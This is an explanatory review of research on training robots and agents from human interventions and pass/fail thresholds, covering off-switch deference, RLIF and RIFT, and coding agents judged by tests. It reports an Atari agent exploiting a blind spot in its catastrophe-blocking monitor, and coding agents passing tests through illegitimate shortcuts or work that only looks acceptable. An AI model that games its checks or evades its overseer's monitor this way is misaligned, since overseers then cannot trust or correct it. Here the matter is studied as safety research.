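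Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only their best estimate of that utility never deferred to the human, while robots that also estimated their own uncertainty sometimes did. If communication is penalized, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for asking.

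They also consider a human who cannot tell two options apart when their values differ by at most d. She chooses correctly when the difference is larger, but otherwise returns both options, and the model subtracts a small penalty for her imprecision. If the robot knows that the difference is below d, deferring is worse than deciding for itself. If it is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how it values an undecided human. A cautious robot defers only if the worse of the two possible payoffs from deferring is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, whereas a more permissive one uses the better payoff.

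A real robot has to do something when its owner can't decide, and its default determines whether she is in effect tolerant or strict. If the robot goes ahead unless she objects, she stops it only when U is below −d. If it needs her explicit approval, it goes ahead only when U is above d. In the table, with d at 1, requiring approval is better when the robot expects its action to be harmful (0.03 against −0.10), and going ahead by default is better when it expects the action to be good (1.03 against 0.90).

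Other options are hard to compare because the owner has no set way to trade off her goals, such as cleanliness and quiet. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that if she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days. The robot would treat these reversals as mistakes, which would weaken its reason to defer to her. They recommend letting people say they can't compare the options.

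### Misjudging the human's tolerance

The robot also has to estimate t, and it can be wrong in either direction. Suppose m is −1. If the robot believes its owner is rational but her t is 1, it will defer, expecting to gain 0.08, and will lose 0.10 on average. If it believes her t is 1 but she is rational, it will switch itself off and miss the gain of 0.08. The average loss is about the same in both cases, but only the first error leads to harm.

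Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine a related problem in which a robot receives orders from an imperfect human. A robot that infers her preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. It obeys too little if the model leaves out something she cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant considerations. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) goes further and argues that a system should accept human redirection even if its code contains errors. A robot that defers only because it has calculated that deferring is best could stop if it miscalculated.

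## Policies trained only to avoid interventions

The robots in the off-switch game reason about what their owner wants. Engineers often skip this step and train a robot only to avoid interventions. If the cleaning robot's owner steps in only for work worth less than 4, then work worth 5 and work worth 9 both avoid intervention, so something other than her interventions has to determine which the robot does.

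### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used interventions for the narrower purpose of training a program to play an Atari video game without ever taking an action that a human overseer considered catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any such action with a safe one. The program received a penalty instead of the game's reward for that step. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

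The overseer in this scheme is deliberately tolerant. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a car learning to drive may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian. The interventions determined what the program had to avoid, but it still earned points from the game whenever nobody blocked it. Those points gave it a reason to play well, so the overseer's tolerance did little harm to its play.

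With the Blocker in place, the program played Pong and Space Invaders well without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. A player can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level, and an earlier version of the Blocker had failed to prevent this. After 16 million frames, the program found a place in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it waited there for the Coyote to kill it. So a program that learns to avoid a model of its overseer's interventions can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

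The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. The programs never stopped causing catastrophes entirely, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. When the researchers switched off learning and had the program always choose its most probable action, it no longer attempted any catastrophes.

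Interventions also take longer to collect when the program behaves well. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, the program attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of watching. If the program had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

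### Learning where "good enough" ends

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), has no equivalent of the game's points. They argue that a learner would have to ask the expert about every state to learn the best action in each one. A learner that accepts any good enough action needs to learn only a level set of the value function, here the boundary where an action's cost crosses the bound B.

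EIL divides the record of each drive into three kinds of step:

1. Steps well before an intervention are good enough.
2. The last few steps before an intervention are bad. In the experiments these were the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving, because the car's planner looked that far ahead.
3. The expert's own actions after taking over are examples to copy.

A step can belong to two groups. For instance, if the expert needs a moment to get the car out of trouble, the designer can label the first part of the correction as bad too.

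The learner always takes the action to which it gives the lowest cost Q. Each label becomes a constraint on Q, with a training penalty for violating it:

| Label | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Expert's action | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

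When B is 0, a good-enough action incurs no penalty, whether its cost is −0.1 or −5. Which acceptable action the car picks therefore depends on how the designer's formula for Q extends to actions well inside the boundary. In the experiments, Q was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the curvature of the path and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A car that learned to avoid walls might therefore prefer to stay even further from them, although the lack of interventions gave no evidence for that preference. The third constraint ranks actions only in states where the expert took over.

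#### What the guarantee covers

EIL trains in rounds and refits Q to all the data collected so far after each one. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies learned in N rounds has an average penalty of at most

ε_N + γ_N

on the states it visits itself. Here ε_N is the average penalty of the best single setting of the weights, chosen in hindsight, and γ_N is a regret term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The guarantee also holds if the expert has only a stop button. But a policy with a penalty of zero is one that stays inside the good-enough set and copies the expert correctly. It could still be the least impressive policy in that set.

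Kelly and colleagues' method, HG-DAgger, lacks even this guarantee because it learns only from the expert's corrections. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which one of two turns leads to a bad state, where the expert always takes over. If a learner always takes this turn and then recovers exactly as the expert would, it makes no imitation errors, yet the expert has to intervene on every drive.

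#### The driving results

The rally car was a one-tenth-scale model that had to learn to take a sharp right turn. The expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on the risk of a collision and on jerky steering. Each method had 24 rounds of 70 steps.

| Driver | Expert's steps before the car reliably avoided collisions | Total steps before then | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
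|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Behavioural cloning, which copies recorded demonstrations, never learned to avoid collisions reliably. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with the least data, but its car weaved, probably because it had learned mostly from swerving recoveries. EIL's car drove more smoothly because it had also learned from the stretches where the expert did not intervene.

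EIL's car kept much closer to obstacles than the human did. We would expect this of a learner that aims only to be acceptable, but threshold training alone can't explain the gap. Behavioural cloning has no threshold and tries to copy the human at every step, yet its car came even closer to obstacles. HG-DAgger doesn't train on a threshold either, and its car stayed only 4 cm further away than EIL's. Another possible cause is the car's controller, which chose from a fixed library of 64 short manoeuvres. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the threshold by training several EIL cars with experts who tolerate different distances.

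In simulation, EIL needed less data from the expert than the other methods. It learned best from an expert who was neither very strict nor very lenient. An extremely strict expert never lets go of the controls, which turns EIL into behavioural cloning.

### A penalty for each intervention and no other reward

RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method, drops the three constraints and trains the robot with ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step.

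Luo and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas a car penalized for the intervention learns to avoid the situation.

Suppose the cleaning robot counts each step 1% less than the one before. An intervention 10 steps from now is worth −0.90, one 100 steps from now is worth −0.37, and never being stopped is worth 0. The robot therefore does better by delaying an intervention, and best by avoiding interventions altogether. But once its owner no longer steps in, its total is 0 whether its work is worth 5 or 9, so it gains nothing by improving further.

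#### The guarantee and its assumption

Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the total reward of the best policy, V_exp is that of the expert's own policy, and V_ref is that of the reference policy, the standard by which the expert judges the robot. The discount factor is γ, the expert's margin is δ, and ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the other two policies. The first term takes the smaller of two gaps, so an expert who acts badly but judges well doesn't limit the robot's performance.

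The bound depends on a strong assumption about the expert. In every state, the expert must be more likely than not to intervene if the robot's action is more than δ worse than what the expert or the reference policy would do, and less likely than not to intervene otherwise. The expert must also have no reason to object to either policy. Under these conditions, a robot that minimizes interventions loses at most δ at each step, and these losses add up to the bound's second term.

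This describes a gap trigger that works everywhere and has a small margin. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no policy's total reward can exceed 100. If the robot always acts differently from the other policies, ε is 1, and a δ of 0.1 makes the second term 10. If the expert overlooks losses of 1, which is 1% of the maximum total, the term is 100 and the guarantee is empty, because any policy meets that bound. An owner with a level trigger can easily overlook much larger losses. If she could clean to a standard of 9 but steps in only below 4, she tolerates gaps of up to 5.

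#### How well RLIF works

In a small grid world, RLIF learned the best route from interventions alone. The values it learned differed from the true ones, as expected of a robot that had learned only to avoid interventions.

Luo and colleagues then compared methods on harder simulated tasks, with experts of varying skill. These are the results for the least skilled expert in each task, on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100:

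| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF did far better than the experts who supervised it, while HG-DAgger, which copies their corrections, mostly did not. The timing of the interventions clearly mattered, since random ones gave worse results in all three tasks. But RLIF still scored 75 at hopping with random interventions, which contain no information about how good the robot's behaviour is. Part of its success at hopping must therefore have come from something else, such as the 50 recordings of expert hopping in its starting data.

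Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. These results are impressive for such a simple reward, but the operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be performing suboptimally, which is stricter than accepting anything good enough. Acceptable and excellent work also differ little when the task is to put a peg in a hole.

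These methods still require a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system that gives this job to a second learned agent and keeps the human as a safety backup.

### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Pronovost and colleagues ask what a robot learns from less demanding overseers. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting less:

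d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t)

where the sum runs over all times t from 0 onwards. These shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Its intervention rate is a sum of the same kind, with the probability of an intervention in place of the reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot does one of three things each day: smear mud around (worth 2), vacuum quickly (worth 5) or scrub the floor (worth 9). A policy is then the share of days the robot spends on each action, and the possible policies form a triangle. At each corner, the robot does the same thing every day. If the owner steps in whenever the robot smears mud, and only then, the intervention rate is the share of days it smears mud. The policies that avoid all interventions lie on the side of the triangle between the vacuuming and scrubbing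 corners.

In larger problems the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The policies with the fewest interventions always form one of its faces, which can be a corner, an edge or something larger. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the overseer is by the spread of true reward across this face. In the example, the policies on the edge range from 5 to 9, so the spread is 4. If the owner also intervened to stop quick vacuuming, only the corner for scrubbing would be left. The spread would then be 0, and the robot could learn to do its best work just by avoiding her interventions.

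More generally, every policy on the face is within the spread of the best one there. But the best policy on the face may not be the best overall. If the owner stops the robot from scrubbing because of the noise, the spread is also 0, and the robot vacuums every day.

#### Why RLIF has nothing left to maximize

The reinforcement learning algorithm in RLIF adds a small bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, to the penalty for interventions. Let ω be the weight on this bonus. Pronovost and colleagues assume that at least one policy is never stopped, and then reason as follows:

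1. Remove every action that can cause an intervention, including actions that look harmless but make a later intervention unavoidable. The policies that use only the remaining actions are exactly those on the face.
2. As ω shrinks towards zero, the best policy for the algorithm approaches the face, because the bonus becomes too small to make up for any interventions.
3. All policies on the face have the same intervention penalty, which is zero. Only the bonus distinguishes them, so the algorithm selects the most random one.

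Reinforcement learning on the remaining actions with a reward of zero for everything would give the same result. The cleaning robot would vacuum on half the days and scrub on the other half, for an average of 7. It would behave like the satisficer who is equally likely to choose any acceptable option, even if its owner would much rather have the floor scrubbed. In longer tasks the robot may not choose evenly at each step, because the algorithm also favours actions that leave more room for randomness later.

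The proof is consistent with Luo and colleagues' guarantee. Their expert objects to nearly every action that falls noticeably short, so the policies that avoid interventions differ little.

The weight on randomness can also be too large. The cleaning robot would then choose almost evenly among all three actions and smear mud on nearly a third of days. If it smeared mud on only a tenth of days before training, its owner would have to step in more often after training.

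#### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the same penalty for interventions but replaces the bonus for randomness with a penalty for departing from a prior policy, which might come from copying demonstrations. On the face, the robot then behaves as if its reward for each action were the logarithm of that action's probability under the prior policy, so it prefers what it already tended to do, though it still favours some randomness.

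Suppose the cleaning robot's prior policy is to scrub on 60% of days, vacuum on 20% and smear mud on 20%. Its owner's interventions stop it smearing mud and leave the other two in the same ratio, so the robot scrubs on 75% of days and vacuums on 25%. Its average rises to 8, compared with 7 under RLIF. If the prior policy had favoured vacuuming by the same ratio, the average would be only 6, and RLIF would have been better.

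RIFT never leads to more interventions than the prior policy, and it leads to fewer unless the prior policy was already on the face. However, Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two occupancy measures, no method of choosing among them is best for every reward function. RIFT's advantage therefore depends on whether the prior policy contains the right information.

#### Experiments with different overseers

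The researchers simulated an expert by training a policy on the true reward. In most experiments, the expert had a gap trigger with threshold B. The robot learned its prior policies by copying the expert's demonstrations, with varying success.

In a lunar lander simulation, B was 1, 3 or 5. RLIF performed well when B was small, but did worse as B grew and the stops became less informative. RIFT consistently improved on its prior policy. The difference between the methods was largest when the stops were uninformative and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts. RIFT also did better than RLIF at two simulated walking and running tasks. In one, a two-legged "cheetah" trained with RLIF bounced up and down as it moved slowly forward, while one trained with RIFT ran faster.

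The case closest to a tolerant owner is the level trigger, in which the overseer stops the lander only for descending too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land, but RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never completed the task. RLIF's behaviour also varied greatly between training runs, which fits the claim that avoiding interventions leaves the task underspecified.

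RIFT's prior policy didn't protect it from every gap in the overseer's rule. When the rule was based on horizontal movement and didn't cover crashes into the ground, RIFT sometimes crashed. It also learned behavior that neither the expert nor the prior policy had shown. When the rule was strict enough to stop some of the expert's own descents, RIFT learned to descend more slowly and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

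The researchers also tested overseers who react late or make mistakes. The table gives the share of successful landings:

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Makes a mistaken stop in about 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
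| Makes a mistaken stop in about 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results are uncertain, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points in many rows, but RIFT has a clear advantage in every row except the last. A late stop penalizes the wrong step, and real overseers' reactions vary, as the two operators in Zhang and colleagues' study showed. Missed stops harm RIFT less because they only reduce the average penalty. A mistaken stop also ends the run, so the robot gets no data on what would have happened next.

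The robot also learns to avoid stops, even when the explicit penalty is zero, if the algorithm assumes that no reward can follow a stop. In one test, this assumption alone made the lander's success rate collapse. Pronovost and colleagues avoid the problem by having the algorithm count the reward it would have estimated if the run had continued.

#### A prior policy with nothing to add

If the prior policy chooses at random, RIFT is the same as RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also built a less obvious case in which they expected RIFT to fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone, so it contained no information about the task beyond what the interventions provided. This policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

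The counterexample supports the paper's theory and helps explain the good results elsewhere. The other prior policies had learned from demonstrations by an expert who knew the true reward, so they already contained a lot of information about how to land. The cleaning robot would likewise benefit if its factory program already tended to scrub, but its owner's interventions couldn't give it that tendency.

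Pronovost and colleagues used simulated overseers in all of these experiments because it is hard to control exactly how people intervene. The results therefore don't show how informative real people's interventions are. An experimenter could estimate this by having people supervise a task with a known reward, modelling when they intervene, and comparing the best and worst policies that they would leave alone.

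## Why an agent may settle just above the threshold

A cleaning robot that only has to avoid interventions can do work of any value at or above the threshold of 4. Whether it settles near 4 depends on what else influences its behaviour.

A robot that is indifferent among acceptable behaviours has no incentive to settle near the threshold. It may choose among them at random, as under RLIF, but it has no more reason to do work worth 4 than work worth 9.

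An agent has a reason to settle just above the threshold if it loses reward for the extra work that higher quality takes. Scrubbing takes time and battery power, and a robot's designer may deduct reward for using either. A language model's designer may likewise penalize long answers or heavy computation. Once the work is good enough to keep the owner from intervening, improving it further only lowers the agent's reward.

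Quality may also conflict with another of the robot's aims. Suppose the manufacturer rewards the robot for using the company's cleaning fluid, and too much fluid leaves floors sticky. The robot will make the floor about as sticky as its owner will tolerate. A bigger battery would improve the work of a robot that is short of power, but it wouldn't improve this robot's work.

### What a heavier penalty buys

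Suppose each unit of quality takes the robot one unit of effort, and being stopped is as bad for it as L units of effort. It chooses q to minimize

q + L × P(stopped)

The owner's threshold is 4, and the noise in the owner's judgment of quality is normal with standard deviation σ, so P(stopped) is Φ((4 − q)/σ). The results below are original calculations, not published findings. They also apply to the robot with a conflicting aim if each unit of quality sets that aim back by one unit.

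A small improvement in quality is worth making as long as it reduces the expected penalty by more than the effort it takes. The robot therefore stops improving where

φ((q − 4)/σ) = σ/L

If σ is 0.5 and L is 20, the right-hand side is 0.025. The normal density φ falls to that value 2.35 standard deviations above the centre, so the robot delivers 4 + 2.35 × 0.5, or about 5.2.

| Penalty for being stopped (L) | Quality if σ = 0.5 | Chance of a stop | Quality if σ = 0.1 | Chance of a stop |
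|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 4.3 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 5.6 | 0.07% | 4.4 | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 5.9 | 0.006% | 4.4 | 0.001% |

Making the penalty ten times heavier raises quality by only 0.4, because the robot is already so unlikely to be stopped that it gains little by reducing the risk further. Up to a point, an owner who applies her standard more consistently gets worse work. The robot exceeds 4 only as a safety margin against her noise, and when σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, it needs a margin of just 0.3.

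If the penalty L is too light, the robot does better to make no effort and let its owner stop it. With σ at 0.5, this happens when L is below about 5.1.

Making quality easier to produce doesn't help much either. If each unit took a thousandth as much effort and L were still 20, the robot would deliver only 6.2. If quality took no effort at all, the robot would in theory aim for 10, since better work always makes a stop slightly less likely. But stops are already so rare at 6 that the difference would hardly affect training, so in practice the robot would be close to indifferent between 6 and 10.

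The shape of the noise matters somewhat. With logistic noise of the same standard deviation, the three penalties in the table give 5.2, 5.8 and 6.5. Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds about 0.6, which is still little for such a large change.

### Voters who re-elect above a cutoff

Political scientists have studied a similar problem. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, modelled voters who judge politicians only by results. In each term, the incumbent learns how favourable conditions are, represented by a number θ, then chooses an effort a. The voter sees only the result, a × θ, and re-elects the incumbent if the result is at least a threshold K.

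The incumbent wants to stay in office and dislikes effort, so he never delivers more than K. He either makes exactly the effort needed, K/θ, or makes none and loses.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and keeping office is worth 8 units of effort. If the voter's cutoff K is 4, an incumbent who finds θ to be 0.8 makes an effort of 5 and delivers exactly 4. If θ is 0.4, he would need an effort of 10, more than the office is worth to him, so he does nothing. He meets the cutoff half the time, and the voter gets 2 on average. Raising K to 6 lowers the average to 1.5, because he then gives up in three terms out of four. Lowering K to 2 also gives 1.5, because he succeeds in three terms out of four but delivers only 2 each time.

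Ferejohn's incumbent needs no safety margin because he knows both the cutoff and the conditions before he acts. He resembles the cleaning robot when σ is close to zero. A more valuable office affects him much as a heavier penalty affects the robot. If the cutoff stays the same, he gives up less often but still never exceeds it. Voters gain more if they raise the cutoff as the office becomes more valuable, though this gain eventually stops too in Ferejohn's simplest example, which caps effort.

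Gieczewski and Li (2023), in their comment *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, correct an error in Ferejohn's original paper. They show that voters do better to start with a strict cutoff and become more lenient than to keep the same cutoff in every term, as Ferejohn concluded. A strict cutoff in later terms makes re-election less valuable to the incumbent now. In one example, the incumbent's chance of re-election rises from 50% in the first term towards about 68%.

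Gieczewski and Li also note that the incumbent has no reason to over-perform, because good results don't affect later cutoffs. A robot's owner might be worse off than these voters. If her expectations rise with the quality of the work, a robot that tries to save effort has a reason to avoid doing work good enough to raise them.

The comparison with politicians has limits. Ferejohn assumes that incumbents dislike effort and want to keep their jobs, while a robot has such motives only if its design or training produces them. His voters choose the cutoff that gets the best performance from incumbents, but an owner's tolerance may just reflect how much she dislikes getting up. Because all his candidates are identical, voters can punish an incumbent but can't find a better one, whereas the owner can buy a better robot.

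### Firms at a tax threshold

Companies' tax records show how real decision-makers respond to a threshold. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that cut a firm's tax rate to 15% if it spent enough of its revenue on research and development. From 2008, the usual rate was 25%, and the required share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

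Firms of each size clustered at their own threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before 2008 and didn't cluster then, but they started clustering at 3% once they lost that advantage. This makes the clusters hard to explain by anything other than the tax cut.

Chen and colleagues estimated that in 2011 the programme led the large firms it affected to report about 25% more research spending than they otherwise would have, medium-sized firms 17% more and small firms 10% more. So the threshold mostly led firms below it to report more. But among the firms that could have responded, about half of the large ones and four-fifths of the small ones did not, probably because the programme had other requirements, such as a minimum share of graduates among the staff.

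Some of the increase was not real. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold, which suggests that firms had relabelled them as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

These firms behaved much like the robot for which higher quality takes more effort, but they knew the exact threshold and could plan for it. A robot in training has to discover the threshold by being stopped. The programme also measured how much firms spent on research, not how good the research was.

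### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence from AI systems concerns coding agents. Automated tests give them an explicit threshold, and the people who use the code usually want more from it than passing the tests.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each solution. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to add them to the project. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

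Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the AI models scored about 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The maintainers' reasons varied. Some solutions were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, as one would expect of merely acceptable work. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had passed unacceptable work.

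METR doesn't take its results as evidence of a basic limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would usually get, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

A simple case in *Needle in the Repo* (2026) shows how code can pass every test and still be poor. An agent has to extend an addition function in three steps to handle more types of number. It can write a separate version for each type and still pass the tests, because every sum is correct. But the next person to change how addition works will have to edit several versions.

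Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured this kind of damage. They removed working functions from software projects and had an AI agent rewrite them until the existing tests passed. The same model, in a separate run, then tried to solve a further problem, starting from either the agent's code or the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often with the agent's code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It did equally well in one combination and better in three.

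Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of the difference than the usual measures of tidy code, which mostly failed to explain it. The human version may also have had an unfair advantage, because the later problems and their tests came from projects that contained the human version.

Shortfalls can also appear after people accept the code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of 182 software projects, agents' code needed more corrections than human code and introduced more security weaknesses, although it didn't need more maintenance overall.

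None of these studies shows why the agents fell short. An agent might produce mediocre code because its training didn't reward anything better, because it was saving effort, or because it couldn't do better.

### Agents trained on pass or fail

A training experiment at the technology company Xiaomi comes closer to identifying the cause. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, trained one coding model in two ways. In the first, the model made several attempts at each problem and learned only from whether each attempt passed the tests. If two of eight attempts passed, each pass earned a credit of 0.75 and each failure earned −0.25. Clean and messy passing solutions earned the same credit, so training favored neither.

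In the second, another AI model ranked the passing solutions by qualities such as precision and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some credit then moved from the worse solutions to the better ones, so a strong solution and a middling one might earn 0.81 and 0.69 instead of 0.75 each.

| Measure after the same amount of training | Pass or fail only | With quality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50.2% | 62.2% |
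| Average number of turns per problem | 132.3 | 111.6 |
| Average quality score (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.03 |

The model trained on pass or fail took more turns, so it doesn't seem to have been saving effort. Its results look more like those of an indifferent agent, whose work is uneven but does not cluster just above the threshold. An engineer could easily change this by deducting reward for long solutions, because some kinds of quality would then reduce the reward. Xiaomi's training system can adjust rewards for length in this way.

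The quality scores probably exaggerate the benefit of ranking. They cover only 30 problems and include failed attempts, and the pass-or-fail model had more of these. The AI judge also used the same five criteria that the model trained with rankings had trained on. When only passing solutions were compared, that model's solutions still won about 70% of the time.

### Work that only looks acceptable

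An owner who accepts anything above 4 and gets 4.3 has received what she asked for, even if she hoped for more. She has a different problem if the work is worth 2 but looks like a 5, because what she monitors no longer matches the quality of the work.

An agent that finds good work hard will improve either the work or how it looks, whichever takes less effort. If tidying the visible part of the floor is easier than cleaning all of it, a heavier penalty may produce more tidying and no more cleaning. A higher threshold can have the same effect, although it would improve the work of a robot that doesn't fake its work. The tax cut led the Chinese firms to do real research as well as relabelling.

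The same distinction matters in training. The Qwen Team, a developer of AI models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that 28.57% of its coding agent's results on three benchmarks passed the tests through illegitimate shortcuts, while 40.22% passed honestly. After the team screened out badly designed problems and monitored how the agent reached its answers, shortcuts fell to 0.56% and honest passes rose to 60.53%. If these are all shares of the same attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who looked only at that rate would have thought the agent had got worse, when it had got much better at the real task.

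An agent's work can look better than it is even when the agent takes no shortcut. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes by coding agents that people had accepted as speed improvements. Eighteen made the software faster, while nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. Of the 28 sets of tests that came with the changes, 17 also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. The reviewers may have meant to accept only real improvements but lacked a good way to recognize them.

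### What could keep an agent well above the threshold

An agent may do better than it has to because of what it learned earlier. Language models first learn from large amounts of human writing and code, much of it by people whose standards were higher than any test requires. Xiaomi's model had also learned from examples before its pass-or-fail training, which may be why its quality score stayed well above the bottom of the scale. METR found that the improvement from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to its Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, even though the benchmark's tests don't measure it. Good habits may have carried over from other training, but Anthropic could also have trained for code quality directly.

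Graded feedback gives an agent a reason to keep improving, provided the grades measure something that the pass mark leaves out. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the share of tests it passed instead of only for passing all of them. The model learned faster at first but ended up about as good as it did under the all-or-nothing reward. This is unsurprising, because a solution that passes every test earns the full reward either way. Quality grades also fail if they replace the pass mark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that learned to write empty programs when its reward depended only on code quality.

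A threshold can also improve things it doesn't measure. English hospitals were under strong pressure to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and many patients left the department just before the limit. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although doctors also admitted more of them to hospital. Speed was part of good care here, so clustering at a pass mark doesn't prove that the work is bad.

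Competition is another possible safeguard. In Ferejohn's model, voters have more control when there are more parties, because a defeated incumbent is then less likely to return to office. Real competitors also differ in quality, so a customer may judge a robot against its rivals rather than against a fixed standard.

But competition between robots doesn't always raise quality. Suppose an owner switches robots when hers is more than 1 worse than its rival, and losing her is as bad for the robot as 20 units of effort. By the earlier calculation, with σ at 0.5 each robot does best to stay about 1.2 above her switching point, which is 0.2 better than its rival. Each keeps overtaking the other until both reach the top of the scale. With σ at 0.1, the safety margin is only 0.3, so each does best to be 0.7 worse than its rival. Both then decline until they reach a level she won't accept from any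 robot.

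## Training agents to do better than the threshold requires

An owner who steps in only when the score falls below 4 shows her cleaning robot what to avoid but not what to aim for, so the robot's designer has to find a target elsewhere. If the owner sometimes cleans the floor herself, one possible target is for the robot to do at least as well as she does in every respect.

### Beating every demonstration

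*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* treats a demonstration as behaviour the demonstrator found acceptable, which may be far from the best possible. For example, a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may still be content with the landing.

In this model, each demonstration has an aspiration set, a list of standards that it met. Each standard consists of weights on cost features, such as distance from the landing pad, and a threshold that a trajectory's weighted cost must fall below. The learner doesn't estimate these standards, which can change from one demonstration to the next as the demonstrator improves or gets tired.

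It relies on a theorem instead. If the robot's trajectory is no worse than a demonstration on any cost feature, its weighted cost is no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weights. The demonstration's cost was below the threshold, so the robot's must be too, and the demonstrator will accept the trajectory. The learner doesn't need to know the weights or the threshold.

To train towards this, the researchers use a measure called subdominance. For each feature k it is

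max(0, α_k × (robot's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

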